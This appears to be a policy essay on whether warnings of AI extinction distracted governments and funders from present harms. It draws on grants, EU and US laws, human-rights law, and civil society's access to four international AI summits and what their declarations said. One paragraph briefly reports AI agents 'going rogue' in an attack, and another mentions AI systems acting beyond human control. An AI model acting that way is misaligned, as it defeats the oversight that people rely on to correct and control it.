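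Talk of existential risk may not have captured much of the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against existential risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

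### Money

Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research, far more than most digital rights groups can hope for. The figure is evidence that existential risk draws funding away from present harms only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on those harms, but much of it came from donors who became interested in AI because of existential risk.

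Some groups working on present harms were receiving more money than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related public concerns. These are only a few grants, and foundations often take months to decide, so funding could still have fallen later.

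Money can also buy access to politicians. Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a technology adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship is good evidence of access, but Müller and Spielkamp do not identify a measure on present harms that failed because of it.

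### Laws and government agendas

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, have examined the distraction argument most systematically. They reconstruct it from journalism and opinion pieces, including a report of remarks that Gebru made at RightsCon, Access Now's own conference, in June 2023. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns those debates towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would take attention from present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported, while accepting that some trade-offs are possible. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

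Their evidence on legislation is mostly American. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. So politicians could still attend to present harms after existential risk became prominent. But this doesn't show that they gave those harms as much attention as they otherwise would have, and two examples are weak evidence about governments in general.

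Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about Bletchley. They accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but say this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The British government had similarly argued that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to present harms. That would be a good answer if those processes were working, but Access Now thinks they mostly are not. Companies also sell surveillance technology across borders, so present harms need international rules too.

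Displacement is also most plausible on government agendas, because a two-day summit has limited hours and a ministry has limited staff. A proper test would compare how governments divided their time before and after 2023, and estimate how they would have divided it if the warnings of extinction had never caught on. No such study seems to exist.

The EU AI Act would be a good case for studying whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Besides restricting particular uses of AI, it makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which it defines to include risks to fundamental rights as well as public safety. The Act therefore addresses both concerns, at least on paper. Negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models and on police use of biometrics in the same final talks in December 2023, and effort spent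 on one may have weakened the other.

Access Now has not shown that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms, and its more recent complaints about the EU's AI Act have a different cause. In February 2026 it published a joint call to save a transparency rule for high-risk systems, which the EU was considering deleting in the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. The Omnibus was meant to reduce the burden of regulation and had little to do with fear of extinction.

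### Does the fear suit the industry?

Müller and Spielkamp give the best reason for suspicion. They argue that the distant danger costs companies nothing if AI remains controllable, and that if it becomes uncontrollable and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, companies can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid paying for the harm they are doing now. This argument is strong against voluntary research programmes but weak against anyone who wants the law to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models, since such a law would cost companies money immediately.

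Many people worried about existential risk want such laws. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom said it could burden the state's AI companies. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose models, despite resistance from parts of the industry. After the Hugging Face attack, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called for government oversight in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported that the attack had strengthened such demands more widely.

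The distraction argument can also serve companies' interests. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those making it. He wanted current problems to get full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta had plenty to gain from avoiding rules on its most advanced models, but Clegg could still be right, just as OpenAI's warnings could be true even though it has an interest in appearing powerful.

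### Effective altruism and human rights

Access Now's charge that effective altruism is "radically utilitarian" refers to a real way of reasoning. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Adding 100 trillion people who might live in the future raises that to about 100 million. By this reasoning, the policy outweighs almost anything a government could do for a family wrongly accused of fraud, even if the one-in-a-million figure is a guess.

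Müller and Spielkamp object that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, and Access Now's rights-based approach starts from the same premise. They conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. This is a strong objection to people who rely only on weighing benefits against harms, but many who fear existential risk don't. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone now alive, and want governments to prevent it, without assigning any value to future people.

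Human rights law gives its own reason to care about existential risk. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died yet. It applied this reasoning to weapons of mass destruction and climate change. Rights advocates seldom extend it to AI catastrophe. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* calls "AI safety" in its present form a distraction and recommends the same treaty as a guide to governing AI. It lists privacy, non-discrimination and several other rights, but not the right to life.

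The duty protects only people who are alive, so it does not support calculations about trillions of future lives. It requires only reasonable precautions, which leaves governments to decide how much to spend on each threat. An AI-aided biological attack falls under the duty fairly easily, because governments already know what such an attack could do and how to prepare for one. Extinction caused by an AI system that nobody has yet built is a harder case, and a court would probably want much better evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

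## Did human rights and civil society fare better when the summits turned away from catastrophic risk?

Civil society groups got into the later summits more easily but gained little influence over them, and by New Delhi the governments' declaration no longer mentioned human rights. Rights did not gain as the focus on catastrophe faded, so that focus was probably not the main thing keeping them out.

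The four summits are only a rough test of this question. The host, the number of guests, the American government and AI itself all changed along with the agenda, so any difference between two summits could have several causes. The focus on catastrophic risk was still strong in Seoul and dropped sharply in Paris, rather than fading gradually. The guest lists are also incomplete, and most judgments of the summits come from groups that wanted more influence for themselves.

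### Who got in

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley, has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society". Most are universities, academies and research institutes. About 18 are non-profits outside universities and the state. Roughly seven of those work on extreme risks from AI or fund such work, and about as many are known for work on present harms. The list does not include Access Now, Amnesty International or any trade union. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry organisations, half of them based in the United States.

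Two Amnesty staff members slightly overstated the case when they wrote in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that "No human rights groups were in the room". The participant list includes the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body. But being listed did not guarantee access to every discussion. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that organisers have consistently kept the second day of the summits for closed talks between governments and companies, with almost no civil society present.

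Matt Clifford, who helped lead the British preparations, said the organisers were keeping the summit small because Bletchley Park had limited space and he wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He planned to divide the places roughly evenly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. DIGIT quoted him as saying this meant "very tough choices about invitations". In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government promised other opportunities to contribute beforehand and said the guests would be people who had "already done thinking in this area".

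A narrow agenda had advantages too. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda, and one of the few where the United States and China discussed it together. Such discussions are easier to manage with 100 people than with thousands. But the size of the venue explains only the number of groups invited, and the organisers still had to choose among them. An agenda built around frontier AI favoured the companies that make it and the researchers who study its dangers, so the framing probably helped keep rights groups out of Bletchley.

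Some of the critics admitted to the summit issued a joint statement on the first day, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Its twelve signatories included individual researchers and organisations such as AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones that would require independent testing, impose liability for harm and give regulators real powers. They also wanted research that informs policy to be independent of the industry, and did not want governments to use the need for more research as a reason to delay.

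The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed the communiqué, presumably because its demands would help with those risks too. A regulator that can order tests and punish companies is useful against both a discriminatory welfare system and a model that helps someone make a weapon. The open letter that Access Now signed had asserted that work on present harms would help with future ones. The communiqué explained why: a society that lacks laws and institutions for today's problems will be unprepared for later ones. The signatories acknowledged that they were "a limited few" and could not represent everyone whom AI affects.

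Access was worse at Seoul, even though the hosts had added "inclusivity" to the agenda. The official list of participants, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine entries under academia and civil society and 18 under industry, and Access Now is again absent. The day before the summit, six South Korean organisations objected to "an elite club of a few developed countries", according to *South Korea, Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* (2024). In the full statement, Minbyun and the other groups complained that the official notice did not properly explain how the summit would work or who its stakeholders were. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which attended both summits, told Computer Weekly that the lack of civil society and trade unions at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".

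The Paris summit involved more groups in its preparations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a working group they chaired, which met for seven months with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Access Now attended the summit, and Amnesty planned to send its technology director, Damini Satija. But in Amnesty International's *France AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025), Satija called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" and said the organisers had not supported rights advocates who needed visas to enter France, which particularly affected people from Global Majority countries. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, said she hoped Paris had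 set "the floor and not the ceiling" for participation.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) records that the initiative and an Indian research centre brought close to 50 academic and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to the city. But *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. The American scholar Alondra Nelson, who had signed the Bletchley communiqué, criticised this exclusion while speaking on a panel in a far-off room, in the last session of the last day.

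Amnesty International said in *Global/India* that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". This is hard to reconcile with the many sessions, including Access Now's own, unless Amnesty meant engagement that could change the outcome. Hickok and colleagues describe the problem more precisely as a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions.

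### What governments wrote about human rights

The declarations are easier to compare than the guest lists, although counting words is a crude way to do it.

| Text | Mentions of "human rights" | Names human rights law? | Names "catastrophic" or "severe" danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 1 | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 2 | Yes | Yes |
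| Paris statement (2025) | 3 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 0 | No | No |

Amnesty's staff wrote in PoliticsHome that the Bletchley Declaration paid "mere lip service" to human rights, because it did not refer to governments' obligations under existing law. The declaration does omit those obligations. In the UK Government text, the governments welcome past efforts to protect rights, hope that AI will help people to enjoy them, and include their protection in a long list of issues that need attention, but they accept no duty. They do call the issues on that list "critically important" and affirm the urgency of addressing them.

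The ministers in Seoul came closer to what Amnesty wanted, unexpectedly in a paragraph about AI models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In that paragraph, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) refers to states' obligations under international human rights law. The shorter *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) names no such danger and mentions human rights once, in general terms. A government can evidently discuss catastrophe and human rights law in the same paragraph, though this reference was brief and did not concern discrimination or surveillance.

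The agenda in Seoul was also a little broader. Britain announced £8.5 million for research that included "systemic AI safety", meaning the effects of AI on society as a whole. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had publicised the 2023 letter, told Computer Weekly that Seoul's main positive was its greater attention to known harms. This is compatible with Davies's complaint, because governments can discuss more kinds of harm without inviting the people who suffer them.

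The Paris statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has the strongest wording on rights of any in the series. It describes an approach that will enable AI to be "human rights based", but mentions human rights law only in a list of subjects for "global reflection", along with innovation and intellectual property. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), by the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, calls the language "weak and generic". The group also found that the summit had largely ignored risks and paid too little attention to public bodies' use of AI in welfare, migration and policing. It compared Paris unfavourably with the Bletchley Declaration, quoting the governments' warning of "significant risks" and their sense of urgency.

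WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed India's turn from catastrophic risk towards development, but its *Trust in What We See* (2026) warned that this was incomplete without a human rights framework. The summit's declaration had no such framework, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "civil society". At Bletchley, governments had called deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent", while the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs says that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" "remains important".

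### What anyone had to do

None of the summits produced a binding rule, though participants at Bletchley discussed some demanding ones. According to the UK Government chair's summary, several suggested making voluntary commitments legal or regulatory requirements, and someone proposed that in certain circumstances governments should presume models dangerous until their developers proved them safe. Access Now had wanted developers to bear the burden of proof since 2021, though its concern was human rights, while the Bletchley participants were mainly concerned with frontier safety. None of the later declarations puts the burden of proof on developers.

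The chair's summary also records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's work on a treaty covering AI and human rights. But Amnesty's staff wrote in PoliticsHome that Britain and the United States were trying to exclude private companies from that treaty.

Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, which helped to coordinate the 2023 letter against the Bletchley agenda. She wrote in Deccan Herald in February 2026 that Bletchley was "the closest we have come" to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements on technology companies. She also thought it had done the most to bring AI's advocates face to face with their critics. She still called it exclusive, but said that the few civil society guests had visibly influenced the chair's summary. Her praise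 is stronger evidence than praise from the hosts would be, because she was a critic of the summit. However, "requirements" overstates what was achieved, because companies had agreed to the testing voluntarily.

Deshmukh and colleagues similarly say that the original idea of a safety summit was diluted as the theme moved to action and then to impact. They are less nostalgic than Tennison, and think the voluntary agreements at Bletchley and Seoul covered a narrow set of future risks and may have created an illusion of progress while companies carried on as before. They also ask whether civil society should take part in the summits at all. But they observe that Bletchley's emphasis on existential risk provoked a heated debate about existing harms, so it seems to have brought those harms more attention.

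One development after Paris does support the fear that governments will drop work on present harms first. At Bletchley, Britain said its AI Safety Institute would look at everything from bias to loss of control. Soon after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and it stopped considering bias and freedom of expression, as Computer Weekly reported. However, this happened while governments were trying to look less restrictive. At about the same time, the EU dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, a decision that had little to do with fear of extinction.

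### Paris disappointed both sides

Both rights groups and people worried about catastrophe were unhappy with the Paris summit, which suggests that the loss of interest in catastrophe was not a victory for human rights. Anthropic, which develops frontier AI and warns of its dangers, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as did Access Now in a press release that week. In *Paris AI Summit*, Anthropic said governments needed to discuss biological and other weapons, AI systems acting beyond human control, and disruption to jobs. It wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which until then were voluntary. It also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, an aim that suits an American AI company and that rights groups might like less.

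According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the statement's shift from existential threats to human rights, inclusivity and work. But it too called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

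Some campaigners were slow to notice how much the agenda had changed. European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), published by a coalition including Amnesty five days before the summit, again calls potential existential risks "a distraction". Its other complaint, that political leaders saw AI only in terms of growth, productivity and profit, fit the summit much better.

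### Why rights did not gain

The existential-risk framing helps to explain who went to Bletchley, but it can't explain why rights groups had many of the same complaints in Paris and New Delhi, where that framing had mostly gone. Company influence is a better explanation for the complaints across all four summits. Executives had a prominent place at each, and companies benefit from voluntary rules whether the subject is bioweapons or economic growth. After New Delhi, Global Partners Digital complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) of the host government's "visible cosiness" with technology companies in its pursuit of investment. But companies were influential from the start, so their influence alone does not explain why the agenda changed. Anthropic's statement on Paris also suggests that companies did not all want the same thing.

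Competition between states is probably the best explanation for the change. ARTICLE 19 describes how, in the weeks around the Paris summit, President Trump unveiled a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission launched a plan to raise €200 billion. A government seeking such investment has a reason to play down both frontier risks and human rights, since either could lead to regulation. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. India may have left out risk and human rights to win over the two countries that had refused to sign in Paris, both of which endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but there is no direct evidence of this. China, Britain and the United States had all accepted human rights language at Bletchley, so agreement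 on it was possible.

Better access brought so little influence because of how the summits are organized. Hickok and colleagues point out that the series has no permanent secretariat, no settled way to choose hosts and no system for checking whether anyone kept earlier promises. Each host sets the agenda and decides whom to admit, often late, which is hardest on groups that must raise money for travel and apply for visas. Civil society panels also have no defined way to contribute to the text that governments sign. Hickok and colleagues want sessions in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, and they recommend learning from the Internet Governance Forum, a long-running UN meeting with more established rules for participation. These changes would help rights groups as much at a summit on catastrophic risk as at one on economic growth.
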